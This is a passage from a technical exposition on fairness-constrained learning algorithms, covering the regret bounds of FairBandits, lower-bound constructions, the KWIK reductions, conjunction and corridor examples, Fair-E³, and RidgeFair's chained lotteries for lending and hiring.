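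$$2r \approx \sqrt{\frac{2kL}{t}}.$$

A chain between the best class and the worst active class contains at most $k$ intervals. Even if they barely overlap, the two true rates can differ by no more than $k$ widths, so this is the most that the lender can lose in round $t$. Since $1/\sqrt{1} + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{T}$ is about $2\sqrt{T}$, the total is at most about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} k\sqrt{\frac{2kL}{t}} \approx 2\sqrt{2L}\; k^{3/2}\sqrt{T}.$$

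In the early rounds this calculation says nothing, because $k$ widths come to more than 1 until $t$ reaches about $k^3$, and no lender can lose more than one repayment per round. Those rounds contribute a separate term of order $k^3$. Up to logarithms, the full bound is

$$k^{3/2}\sqrt{T} + k^3.$$

The two terms are equal at $T = k^3$. For smaller $T$, the bound is larger than $T$, so it guarantees nothing. For larger $T$, the first term dominates, and Joseph and colleagues state their theorem with that term alone.

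Chaining explains why FairBandits has a larger regret bound than ordinary bandit algorithms. When UCB picks a worse class, it loses at most the width of that class's interval, whereas FairBandits can lose the combined width of a whole chain. Successive elimination also spreads its picks over the remaining classes, but its regret is of order $\sqrt{kT}$ up to logarithms. Requiring it to keep each class until the chain linking that class to the top interval breaks multiplies the bound by $k$.

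The theorem also requires δ to be smaller than $1/\sqrt{T}$. If some interval does not contain the true value, FairBandits may permanently rule out the best class and lose reward in every later round. Such runs can add roughly $\delta T$ to the expected regret, which is 500 repayments for 10,000 rounds at a δ of 0.05. Lowering δ to 0.01 reduces this to 100. The intervals in the three-class example would be only about 4 per cent wider, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

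### Why no fair algorithm avoids the cost

FairBandits looks over-cautious, and Joseph and colleagues say as much before proving that the caution is unavoidable. They construct a set of lending problems on which every δ-fair algorithm, for any δ below 1/8, loses a constant amount per round for a number of rounds of order

$$k^3 \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

In these problems each borrower either repays or defaults, and a coin toss sets the repayment rate of class $i$ at one of two values:

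$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{i}{3k} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1}{3} + \frac{i+1}{3k}.$$

With ten classes, class 1 repays at a rate of 0.367 or 0.400, class 2 at 0.400 or 0.433, and so on up to class 10 at 0.667 or 0.700. The higher rate of each class is the lower rate of the next, so any two neighbouring classes have the same rate with probability 1/4. An equal lottery among all ten classes earns about 0.53 per round on average, while the best class earns about 0.68.

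The lower bound holds even if the lender knows everything about how the rates were set except the results of the coin tosses. Such a lender knows before its first loan that class 10 is better than class 1, since 0.667 exceeds 0.400. It must still give the two classes equal chances, because it cannot tell class 1 from class 2, class 2 from class 3, and so on up to class 10.

The definition of fairness fixes the true rates and concerns how often the lender's history contains an unfair choice. To prove the lower bound, Joseph and colleagues instead had to fix a history and determine which preferences the lender could show without violating fairness. They connect the two by drawing the rates a second time.

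We can illustrate the idea with cards. We simulate the lender a million times, tossing fresh coins for the rates each time, and write each run's true rates and full record of loans and repayments on a card. If the lender is δ-fair, the share of cards with an unfair choice is at most δ, apart from sampling error. We then sort the cards into piles with identical records and shuffle the true rates among the cards within each pile. The deck still contains the same combinations of rates and records, so the share of unfair cards has not changed. But the rates on each card are now a random draw from all those that could have produced its record, weighted by their probability given the record. This weighting is called the *posterior distribution*. The formal proof redraws the rates from this distribution and uses Bayes' rule to show that the joint distribution of rates and records stays the same.

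If the lender has departed from an equal lottery at some point in a pile, two neighbouring classes must have had different chances, because all the chances would be equal if every class had the same chance as the next one. If the record leaves a probability above $2\delta$ that those two neighbours have the same true rate, more than a fraction $2\delta$ of the cards in the pile are unfair. Since at most a fraction $\delta$ of the whole deck is unfair, such piles hold at most half of the cards. In the remaining runs, which are at least half of the total, either the lender has held an equal lottery throughout, or its record gives one of the two possible rates for some class a posterior probability of at least $1 - \sqrt{2\delta}$. This is because two neighbours are equal only if both have the rate they share, and the probabilities of these two events multiply, so if the product is at most $2\delta$,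 one of them is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$.

Determining a class's rate takes many loans because the two candidates are only $1/(3k)$ apart. Over $m$ loans, the expected number of repayments differs by $m/(3k)$, while the actual number varies by chance by about $\sqrt{m}/2$. The difference exceeds the chance variation only when $m$ is of order $k^2$. Suppose class 5 of the ten has a rate of either 0.500 or 0.533. After 100 loans, the lender would expect 50 or 53 repayments, with a standard deviation of 5, so it has learned almost nothing. After 900 loans, it would expect 450 or 480, with a standard deviation of 15, and can begin to tell the two rates apart. Greater confidence requires more loans, which explains the factor $\ln(1/\delta)$.

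Under an equal lottery, each class receives one loan in $k$, so collecting about $k^2$ observations of any class takes about $k^3$ rounds. The lender loses a constant amount in each round.

A narrower ladder extends the argument to longer runs. If every step is multiplied by a factor $w < 1$, the lender loses $w$ times as much per round but needs $1/w^2$ times as many rounds to tell the rates apart. The total loss is of order $k^3/w$ over $T = k^3/w^2$ rounds. In terms of $T$, the loss is of order $k^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, which matches the order of the upper bound for FairBandits.

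The proof uses only pairs with exactly equal rates, so the lower bound still holds under the weaker rule that protects only equals. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, point out that a lower bound is stronger when it is proved for such a minimal rule. The bound also applies to any rule that includes the 2016 condition and adds further requirements.

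### Ten classes and a hundred

Without a fairness rule, the benchmark is regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$, which UCB exceeds by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$. According to *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025), a variant called MOSS removes that factor by adding a smaller bonus for arms it has already tried many times.

The table compares the two rates, $\sqrt{kT}$ and $k^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the orders of magnitude mean anything.

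| | 10 classes, no fairness rule | 10 classes, fair | 100 classes, no fairness rule | 100 classes, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds before the bound guarantees anything | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Regret after 1 million rounds | 3,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Regret after 100 million rounds | 30,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

Past the start, the fair bound is $k$ times the other bound at any number of rounds. The first row matters more in practice. A lender that makes one loan a day takes just under three years to reach 1,000 rounds and over 2,700 years to reach a million, while a website that makes a million choices a day reaches a million rounds in one day.

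The constants and logarithms make the real waiting times much longer. On the ten-class ladder with δ at 0.05, the rates of neighbouring classes differ by at most 0.067. Even at that gap, FairBandits needs roughly 12,000 loans per class before the neighbours' intervals separate. That is more than 120,000 rounds of equal lottery, compared with 1,000 in the table.

### A cost of learning, and a worst case

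The lender incurs this loss only while it learns. Once the best class has separated from the rest, FairBandits always lends to that class, which is both fair and optimal. Under Lipschitz fairness, by contrast, the loss can be permanent.

The period of equal treatment can hurt applicants as well as the lender. While ten classes share one chain, someone from the best class has a one-in-ten chance of a loan each time, the same as someone from the worst. This is not unfair under the 2016 rule, and later applicants benefit from what the lender learned. But with a hundred classes on a ladder, the lender could close before the period ends, in which case the strongest applicants would never get better odds than the weakest.

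How long the lottery lasts depends strongly on how the true rates are arranged. If one of a hundred classes has a repayment rate of 0.9 and the rest have 0.5, the best class separates once the intervals are narrower than 0.4, which takes about 310 loans per class, or 31,000 rounds, at a δ of 0.05. On the hundred-class ladder, the same algorithm with the same δ would need well over 100 million rounds before neighbours separated. Fairness greatly slows learning when closely spaced classes together cover a wide range, because each class's interval then links those of its neighbours. A lender that divides a continuous credit score into many narrow bands would produce such a ladder. With fewer and broader bands it would learn faster, but it would also treat a wider range of applicants as identical, and the fairness rule does not protect applicants from being placed in the wrong band.

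*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives another reason to read the cubic cost as a worst case. It still uses chaining, but for a platform that picks one of a fixed set of video creators for each arriving viewer. The viewer's profile is the context, and each creator's expected reward is a linear function of it. The fairness rule is stricter than the 2016 one because it covers every viewer who could have arrived, not only those who did. Even so, regret over $T$ rounds need rise only from order $\ln T$ to order $\ln^2 T$, and Zhang and Wang prove that no algorithm satisfying their rule with a failure probability of order $1/T$ can do better.

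A rough calculation shows where the extra logarithm comes from. At round $t$, their algorithm treats two creators as linked if their estimated rewards are within about $\sqrt{\ln T / t}$ of each other. Near-ties are rare by assumption, so the share of viewers for whom two creators are that close is of the same order. The platform loses at most about that much reward on each such viewer, so its expected loss in round $t$ is about $\ln T / t$, which adds up to $\ln^2 T$. A platform free to choose the creator with the highest estimated reward errs mainly when two creators differ by less than the estimation error, about $1/\sqrt{t}$. Its expected loss in round $t$ is therefore about $1/t$, which adds up to $\ln T$.

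Two features of this setting keep regret low. Because viewers vary, no two creators stay nearly tied for everyone, whereas on the ladder the same near-ties recur in every round. Zhang and Wang also assume that each creator is clearly the best choice for some share of viewers, so the platform keeps collecting informative data about all of them without a lottery. On the ladder, only classes at the top are ever best. Their result is consistent with the cubic bound because it treats the number of arms as fixed and describes only growth in $T$. Contexts do not always help, since for some types of reward function the regret of a fair algorithm is exponential in the number of features.

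With only two arms, there is no third arm to link their confidence intervals. Zhang and Wang prove that in this case an existing algorithm for smooth reward functions, designed to maximize reward, already satisfies their fairness rule, because showing that one arm is worse also shows that the other is better. With three arms, proving that one arm is not the best doesn't establish how it compares with the other suboptimal arm, so dropping only one of the two may be unfair.

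A lender that cannot wait that long could relax the rule. Kontalexi allows one arm's selection probability to exceed another's by up to a tolerance ε without proof that the first arm is better. Her algorithm sorts the active arms into groups, from the top of the chain downwards, and gives each arm in the top group the highest chance that keeps neighbouring groups within ε of each other. With the original intervals for A, B and C and a tolerance of 0.1, A and B form the top group. Each gets a chance of about 0.367, and C gets 0.267.

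The relaxation lowers the regret bound to about

$$\min\left(\sqrt{1/\varepsilon},\; k\right)\sqrt{kT}.$$

The tolerance limits how many groups in the chain the lottery must include. If the chances fall by ε from each group to the next until they reach zero, $m$ groups of one arm each have a total probability of about $m^2\varepsilon/2$. The total cannot exceed 1, so $m$ is at most about $\sqrt{2/\varepsilon}$, however many arms there are. For a hundred classes and a tolerance of 0.01, the factor multiplying $\sqrt{kT}$ falls from 100 to about 10. For ten classes, the same tolerance does not improve the bound.

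In an equal lottery among a hundred classes, each class has a chance of only 0.01, so under the relaxed rule a tolerance of 0.01 would let the lender give one class that chance and an equally good class none. The relaxed rule therefore protects least when there are many classes, which is also when the original rule adds the most regret. Defining the tolerance as a ratio of the two chances would prevent this, but then every active class linked to one with a positive chance would also need a positive chance, and the lottery would again have to reach the end of the chain.

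## When the cost of fairness becomes exponential

FairBandits works with a fixed list of classes, each with a single repayment rate. When applicants come with contexts, the lender has to judge people unlike anyone it has lent to, and how long it must keep choosing by lottery depends on the kind of function that links an application to repayment. Joseph and colleagues showed that a fair lender can learn some families of functions in a manageable number of rounds, but that for another family the number of rounds doubles with every feature added to the application form. They proved both results by relating fair learning to an older model of prediction in which a learner may decline to answer.

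### Predict accurately or abstain

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK model, in which a learner predicts the values of an unknown function $f$ from a known family. In each round an adversary picks an input $x$, and the learner outputs either a number or "I don't know". The run fails if any number is more than $\varepsilon$ away from $f(x)$, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$. The learner sees an observation of $f(x)$, possibly a noisy one, only when it answers "I don't know". The *KWIK bound* $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ limits how many times it may give that answer, however long the run.

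The simplest case is a single class of applicants with one repayment rate. The learner abstains until it has seen

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

outcomes, then answers with their average for ever. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, that takes 738 outcomes.

A KWIK bound can be small even when the number of possible inputs is large. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar with $n$ regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless one particular peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict which evenings will end in a fight. With 20 regulars there are about a million possible crowds but only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The owner abstains only when the remaining pairs imply different outcomes for the evening, so each abstention eliminates at least one pair, and the owner abstains at most 379 times.

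### From abstentions to fair lotteries

KWIKToFair turns any KWIK learner into a fair lender. It runs one copy of the learner for each of the $k$ populations and gives each copy the morning's application from its population. If any copy abstains, the lender chooses uniformly at random among all $k$ applicants. If every copy makes a prediction, the lender forms an interval extending $\varepsilon$ on either side of each prediction and chooses uniformly at random among the applicants chained to the highest interval, as in FairBandits.

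| Predictions | $\varepsilon$ | Intervals | Chances of a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.05 | [0.67, 0.77], [0.55, 0.65], [0.40, 0.50] | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.72, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.07 | [0.65, 0.79], [0.53, 0.67], [0.38, 0.52] | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 0.72, 0.60, "I don't know" | 0.05 | [0.67, 0.77], [0.55, 0.65], [0, 1] | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In the last row, adding an unfamiliar third applicant reduces the strongest applicant's chance of a loan by two thirds. The third applicant might be better than the first or worse than the second, so the lender cannot safely rank any of them.

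The lottery is fair for the same reason as in FairBandits, since every number is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth except with probability $\delta$.

To bound the regret, take the rounds with an abstention first. If a copy abstains and its applicant loses the lottery, there is no outcome to learn from, so KWIKToFair resets that copy to its state before the round, as though the applicant had never come. A copy therefore makes progress in only about one in $k$ of the rounds in which it abstains, and it can hold things up for about $k \cdot m$ rounds. All $k$ copies together account for about $k^2 m$ rounds, each costing at most one repayment. In the remaining rounds the chain spans at most $k$ intervals of width $2\varepsilon$, so the lender loses at most $2k\varepsilon$. Apart from a separate term of order $k^3$, the total is about

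$$k^2\, m(\varepsilon,\delta) + 2k\varepsilon T.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the loss per round but lengthens the period of abstentions, so the designer picks the value that balances the two terms.

### Linear rewards

Suppose each population's repayment probability is a weighted sum of $d$ features, with unknown weights. Without noise, such a function is easy to learn in the KWIK sense. If applicants with features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) have values 3 and 1, an applicant with features (0, 1, 1) must have value 2, because (0, 1, 1) is the difference between the first two vectors. These values don't determine the value of (0, 0, 1), so the learner abstains on that applicant. Each abstention adds a feature vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so the learner abstains at most $d$ times.

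Real repayments are noisy, and the learner must average over many of them. For that case Li, Littman and Walsh report a KWIK bound of order $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ up to logarithms, from an algorithm by Strehl and Littman. Putting this into the regret formula and setting the two terms equal, without constants, gives

$$\frac{k^2 d^3}{\varepsilon^4} = k\varepsilon T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon = \left(\frac{k d^3}{T}\right)^{1/5} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{regret} \approx k\varepsilon T = T^{4/5}k^{6/5}d^{3/5}.$$

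A fair lender can therefore learn linear rewards, but slowly. When the number of rounds grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000, a regret bound of order $T^{4/5}$ falls, per round, to about 40 per cent of its earlier value, compared with 10 per cent for a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. The $T^{4/5}$ bound guarantees nothing until $T$ passes about $k^6d^3$, which is 729,000 rounds for three populations and ten features. Much of this slowness comes from the general-purpose conversion, and later algorithms designed for linear rewards have better bounds.

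### Reading predictions off a fair algorithm

KWIKToFair leaves open whether a better designed fair algorithm could do without such cautious predictions. Joseph and colleagues showed that it could not by giving a reverse conversion, FairToKWIK, which turns any fair algorithm with low regret into a KWIK learner.

FairToKWIK gives the fair algorithm a choice between two arms. One is an applicant whose repayment probability $f(x)$ is unknown. The other has a known expected reward, which FairToKWIK can set to 0, $\varepsilon/2$, $\varepsilon$, and so on up to 1. For each applicant, FairToKWIK computes the selection probabilities the fair algorithm would use at every reward setting, without changing that algorithm's history.

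Suppose an applicant repays with probability 0.63 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, so the dial moves in steps of 0.1. A fair algorithm with enough data on the applicant gives them a higher chance of being chosen than the dial at every setting up to 0.6, and a lower chance from 0.7 upwards. FairToKWIK outputs the highest setting at which the applicant had the higher chance, 0.6. If the algorithm gives equal chances at one setting, say 0.6, the output drops to 0.5, which is still within 0.2 of the true probability. If it gives equal chances at two or more settings, FairToKWIK outputs "I don't know".

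The numbers are accurate because the fair algorithm may favour the applicant only if $f(x)$ exceeds the dial's setting, and the dial only if $f(x)$ is below it.

The abstentions are few because the algorithm has low regret. Two settings are at least $\varepsilon/2$ apart, so the distances from $f(x)$ to each of them add up to at least $\varepsilon/2$. FairToKWIK picks one of the two settings at random and has the algorithm actually play that round. A coin toss between the arms loses, on average, half the distance between their rewards, so the expected loss is at least $\varepsilon/8$. After $m$ abstentions the total expected loss is at least $m\varepsilon/8$, which cannot exceed the algorithm's regret bound $R(m)$. For example, if $R(m) = C\sqrt{m}$, then $m$ is at most $64C^2/\varepsilon^2$.

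The conversion needs a very small failure probability, of order $\varepsilon\delta/T$, because it checks every dial setting in every round. The family of functions must also include a function that can produce the dial's values. Even with these conditions, fair learning with low regret is possible exactly when KWIK learning with few abstentions is possible, up to polynomial factors.

### Why fairness requires this kind of knowledge

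An ordinary bandit algorithm can act on a guess and lose some reward if the guess is wrong. The 2016 rule does not let a fair learner favour anyone on a guess. When the learner is uncertain which individual is better, its only safe option is to choose between them with equal probability, which reveals its uncertainty to an observer.

The dial gives wrong readings for UCB. In the earlier example, UCB had a confidence interval from 0.485 to 0.915 for class B, whose true repayment rate was 0.7. UCB would choose B over any known reward below 0.915, so a dial with steps of 0.1 would read 0.9, which reflects UCB's most optimistic estimate rather than the true rate. An algorithm that held equal lotteries forever would be perfectly fair, but FairToKWIK would then abstain on every applicant.

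*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) places KWIK at one end of a scale and the *mistake-bound* model at the other. In the mistake-bound model, the learner must always predict and is judged by how many mistakes it makes. Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses instead of abstaining. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can be exponentially harder, and this is where fairness makes learning so difficult.

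### Yes/no features and the doubling cost

A *conjunction* is a list of required features. Suppose an application form has $d$ yes/no questions, and applicants from a population repay if they have every feature on that population's list and default otherwise. Joseph and colleagues give the example of a list that requires a college degree, a clean driving history and no previous default. The lender doesn't know the lists.

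Their unfair algorithm, ConjunctionBandit, starts by assuming that each population's list contains all $d$ features. If some applicants have every feature still on their population's list, it lends to one of them at random. Otherwise, it lends to one of the $k$ applicants at random, and if that person repays, it removes every feature the person lacked from their population's list.

Here are three mornings with two populations, A and B. In both, the only true requirement is that the applicant has never defaulted.

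| Morning | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Who would repay | Chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | degree, no past default | clean driving, no past default | both | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | degree, no past default | degree, no past default | both | 1, 0 |
| 3 | degree, clean driving | degree, no past default | B only | 1/2, 1/2 |

On the first morning, neither applicant has all three features. Suppose A's applicant wins the draw and repays, so the algorithm removes clean driving from A's list. On the second morning, A's applicant has every feature on the shorter list and is certain to get the loan. B's applicant has the same features and would also repay, but has no chance because B's list still includes clean driving. The 2016 rule forbids this unequal treatment.

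Passing over a creditworthy applicant from B costs the lender nothing when the applicant it chooses from A repays, so the mistake doesn't add to its regret. As long as there is always an applicant from A who meets A's list, the lender collects a repayment every morning and never tries anyone from B without a clean driving record. B's list therefore never gets shorter, and the lender can repeat the same wrong indefinitely.

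ConjunctionBandit loses reward only on mornings like the third, when no applicant has every feature on their population's list but someone would repay. On such a morning the lottery picks that person with probability $1/k$, and their repayment removes at least one feature from their population's list. Each list can lose at most $d$ features, which takes about $kd$ such mornings, so total expected regret across the $k$ populations is at most $k^2d$, however long the lender operates.

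A fair lender would have tossed a coin on the second morning, since B's true list might or might not have included clean driving. It must keep doing so as long as any doubt remains, and an adversary can prolong the doubt. Suppose applicants from some population repay only if they have all $d$ features. The adversary sends one applicant for each combination of features, starting with none, then each single feature, then each pair, and so on. No earlier defaulter had all the features of the current applicant. The record is therefore consistent with a list of exactly those features, under which the applicant repays, and with the full list, under which they default. The learner has to abstain on every combination except the complete one, for a total of $2^d-1$ abstentions. No family of $2^d$ conjunctions can force more, because each abstention eliminates at least one of them.

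The learner gets very little information from a default, which shows only that at least one of the missing features was needed. A repayment shows that all of them were unnecessary. A learner that predicts default whenever it is unsure makes at most $d+1$ mistakes, because each mistake is a repayment. Li, Littman and Walsh had already used conjunctions to separate the two models, with a weaker lower bound of order $2^{d/2}$. Joseph and colleagues took the stronger bound from Li's doctoral thesis.

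Abstentions turn into regret if the lender also sees a second applicant each morning whose outcome it already knows, with a coin flip deciding whether that person repays. Whether the second applicant will repay or default, the unknown applicant might do the same, so a fair lender must give both an equal chance of getting the loan. The unknown applicant in fact always defaults, so the lender loses half a repayment in expectation whenever the second applicant would have repaid. This averages a quarter of a repayment per round, for a number of rounds of order $2^d$. With 20 features and two populations, ConjunctionBandit loses at most 80 repayments, while any fair algorithm can lose more than 100,000. The formal result requires $\delta$ to be below $1/(2T)$.

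Fair learning can still take exponentially long if applicants arrive at random, which is more realistic than sorting them by how many good features they have. Suppose each of 20 features is a coin toss. A lender can rule out an applicant with ten of them only after someone with at least the same ten has defaulted, and about one arrival in 1,024 has those ten. The choice of conjunctions matters more than the order. Conjunctions treat requirements as absolute and free of noise, which is a rough model of repayment, and a lender with a roughly linear score would face the much milder bound above. How much fairness slows learning therefore depends on the family of functions, and a fair learner can need exponentially long on a problem that an ordinary learner solves easily.

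### When a choice changes later situations

So far, the lender's choice today has not affected who applies tomorrow. Hiring is often different, because the people a firm takes on affect its reputation and who applies next. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the 2016 rule to this setting. Researchers usually model it as a *Markov decision process*, which has $n$ states, such as the current make-up of the workforce and applicant pool, and $k$ actions, such as recruiting from one population or another. Each action leads to a new state, possibly at random, and each state gives a reward between 0 and 1. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value.

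Merit can no longer mean immediate reward. A rule based on immediate reward would forbid the firm to recruit from an unfamiliar population at some short-term cost, even if this gave it a stronger applicant pool later. Jabbari and colleagues therefore use the long-run value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the firm's chances of choosing each action must satisfy

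$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s) \ge \pi(a' \mid s).$$

This changes whom the rule protects. A firm can now fairly reject an applicant who would do the job better in favor of one whose appointment leads to a better applicant pool. Merit now means long-term value to the firm, including effects for which the applicant deserves neither credit nor blame. Jabbari and colleagues also acknowledge that a firm never breaks the rule if it chooses from group A whenever A is better and tosses a coin whenever B is better. The bandit version has the same limit.

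### A corridor that takes a million steps

Their lower bound uses a corridor of $n$ states. In each state the firm can go Right, to the next state, or Left, back to the start. All states pay 0.5 except the last, which pays either 0.5 or 1. Once the firm reaches the last state, it can stay there by choosing Right. In hiring, Right might mean recruiting from an unfamiliar college, with a benefit that appears only after many consecutive years of doing so.

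Until the firm has seen the last state, it cannot tell whether that state has a higher reward than the others. If the reward there is also 0.5, Left and Right are equally good everywhere. A fair firm therefore has to choose between them with equal probability at every step until it reaches the last state, which requires $n-1$ Rights in a row. This takes $2^n-2$ steps on average, which is 1,022 for ten states and 1,048,574 for twenty. A firm free to explore would get there in nine or nineteen steps, respectively.

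If only one of the $k$ actions leads onwards, the number of steps is of order $k^n$. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms come close to optimal behaviour in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. In the bandit problem, the slowdown from fairness was at worst a power of the number of arms, but here it is exponential in the number of states, because the learner has to make a whole sequence of right choices by chance, not just one.

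The optimal policy is still fair, as it was for the lender, provided it divides its choices evenly among equally good actions, so all of the difficulty comes from learning that policy.

### Two ways to loosen the rule

Jabbari and colleagues tried relaxing each side of the definition. *Approximate-choice fairness* lets the probability of a worse action exceed that of a better one by up to $\alpha$, much as Kontalexi's tolerance does for bandits. In the corridor this lets the firm lean towards Right, but only slightly, and a slight lean does not produce long runs. The lower bound falls to order

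$$\left(\frac{k}{1+k\alpha}\right)^n.$$

For two actions, twenty states and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is about 27,000 instead of a million, but it still grows exponentially with the number of states.

*Approximate-action fairness* relaxes the comparison of merit instead. The firm may not favour an action over another whose long-run value is more than $\alpha$ higher, but it may favour either when the gap is smaller. For this version, Jabbari and colleagues built Fair-E³, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states. It adapts E³, an earlier algorithm that tracks which states it has visited often enough to model accurately.

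A state counts as *known* once Fair-E³ has taken enough random walks from it to estimate the rewards, the transitions and the long-run value of every action. In an unknown state, Fair-E³ takes another random walk, which is fair because every action has the same chance. In a known state, it discards all actions whose estimated value is too far below the best, then uses the remaining actions to make two plans, one for earning as much as possible within the known states and one for reaching an unknown state. It follows the exploring plan if that plan has a good enough chance of success, and the earning plan otherwise. Neither plan can break the relaxed rule, since every remaining action is within $\alpha$ of the best.

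Jabbari and colleagues chose E³ mainly for its simplicity. They add that its faster successors would be harder to adapt because these algorithms rely on optimism in the face of uncertainty, which also makes UCB unfair.

### The price of the approximate version

Up to logarithms, Fair-E³ comes close to optimal behaviour after

$$\frac{n^5\, T^*\, k^{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+5}}{\min(\alpha^4,\varepsilon^4)\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^{12}}$$

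steps, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall from the optimum and $T^*$ measures how long the optimal policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern. The number of states now enters only as a fifth power, but the exponential has moved to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the firm looks. For two actions, $k^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is 1,024 at a discount factor of 0.9 and over a million at 0.95. It arises because random walks have to sample the possible sequences of actions over that horizon.

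The formula proves that polynomial dependence on $n$ is possible, but it gives too many steps to be usable in practice. With ten states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and both tolerances at 0.1, it gives more than $10^{27}$ steps. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise it.

They also argue that no approximate-action fair algorithm can avoid an exponential dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their proof uses the corridor again, but one step is questionable. Right is never the worse action there, so a rule that forbids only favouring a substantially worse action does not obviously force the firm to toss a coin. This makes the claim less secure than the lower bound for exact fairness, which follows from the requirement to treat equally good actions equally.

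The relaxed rule gives up that equal treatment. It lets a firm always recruit from one population and never from another, even when both have exactly the same long-run value. Jabbari and colleagues reply that the firm must still learn about both populations to a stated level of confidence before it favours either, which they regard as an improvement on present practice. This requirement protects a population from being passed over because the firm knows too little about it, but it does little for people in a population the firm never chooses.

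### What has happened since

Jabbari and colleagues ended by asking whether any meaningful notion of fairness allows learning in time polynomial in every parameter, including $1/(1-\gamma)$. Nobody appears to have answered this for a rule that compares individual choices by merit. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the original Fair-E³ bound as the result for individual fairness in these problems. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, still cite the original work as showing that meritocratic fairness is incompatible with maximizing utility. This slightly overstates the result, since fairness is incompatible with learning quickly, not with the optimal policy. Jabbari and Wang add that later research turned to constraints on whole populations, and their own model limits the gap between two groups' average scores.

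Other definitions of fairness avoid this exponential growth. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires a fair distribution of total reward among several agents, and its algorithm runs in polynomial time with regret that grows more slowly than $T$. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) imposes fairness constraints on groups throughout learning. For problems with a modest number of states and episodes of fixed length, its algorithm never violates those constraints, with high probability, and its regret also grows more slowly than $T$. Both algorithms can use optimism to explore because their constraints apply to totals or to groups, which allows one person's odds to depend on how little the learner knows about them.

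*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) moves further from the 2016 rule. Its learner maximizes a measure of welfare over several beneficiaries, each with a separate stream of rewards. Whether a single action is a mistake then depends on the rest of the policy, since a choice that favours one beneficiary may be right if other choices make up for it. The usual analyses, which count mistakes or add up regret action by action, therefore do not carry over easily, and neither does a rule that judges each choice separately.

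## Linear rewards: selecting several people, very large choice sets and corrupted data

Converting a KWIK learner into a fair lender works for linear rewards, but the regret bound grows like $T^{4/5}$. In a follow-up to their 2016 paper, Joseph and colleagues reduced this to $\sqrt{T}$ with RidgeFair, an algorithm for linear rewards. RidgeFair also works with any mix of up to $k$ applicants per round, not just one from each population, and the lender may choose one person, a fixed number $m$, or any number.

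### One regression for everyone

Each applicant has a list $x$ of $d$ features, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, $\langle \beta, x \rangle$, with the same unknown weights $\beta$ for everyone. RidgeFair estimates the weights by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large weights, so that an estimate exists even when there is little data. Because the weights are shared, the result of a loan to one applicant also helps to estimate the expected reward of others with similar features, whereas in FairBandits a loan to one class provides no information about the other classes.

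RidgeFair then puts an interval around each applicant's predicted reward. With the penalty set to 1, the interval extends on either side by

$$w(x) = \sqrt{x^{\top} V^{-1} x}\,\left(\sqrt{2d \ln\frac{1+t}{\delta}} + 1\right),$$

where $V$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $x_s x_s^{\top}$ over everyone selected so far. The first factor is small for applicants who resemble people the lender has already tried, and large for unfamiliar ones.

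Suppose there are two features, and the lender has made 99 loans to people with features (1, 0) and 24 to people with features (0, 1). With δ at 0.05, the interval extends 0.66 on either side of the prediction for the first group and 1.32 for the second, which is too wide to distinguish between any applicants. Narrowing the first group's interval to 0.05 on either side would take nearly 29,000 loans to that group, if the second group received as many.

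### Three places for five applicants

When there are several places, the 2016 rule compares applicants' chances of getting any one of them. RidgeFair sorts the applicants into chains and ranks the chains by their highest upper end. It accepts whole chains from the top down until it reaches one with more members than there are places left, then fills those places by an equal lottery within that chain.

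Here are five applicants for three loans, at a time when the intervals have become reasonably narrow.

| Applicant | Interval for repayment probability | Chain | Chance of a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0.80, 0.90] | 1 | 1 |
| B | [0.62, 0.74] | 2 | 2/3 |
| C | [0.55, 0.65] | 2 | 2/3 |
| D | [0.50, 0.58] | 2 | 2/3 |
| E | [0.20, 0.40] | 3 | 0 |

A is certain to get a loan, which leaves two loans for B, C and D. B's interval lies entirely above D's, but B and D have the same chance of a loan because C's interval overlaps both. A lender that took the three highest predictions would choose A, B and C, and would treat D unfairly if D were in fact better than C.

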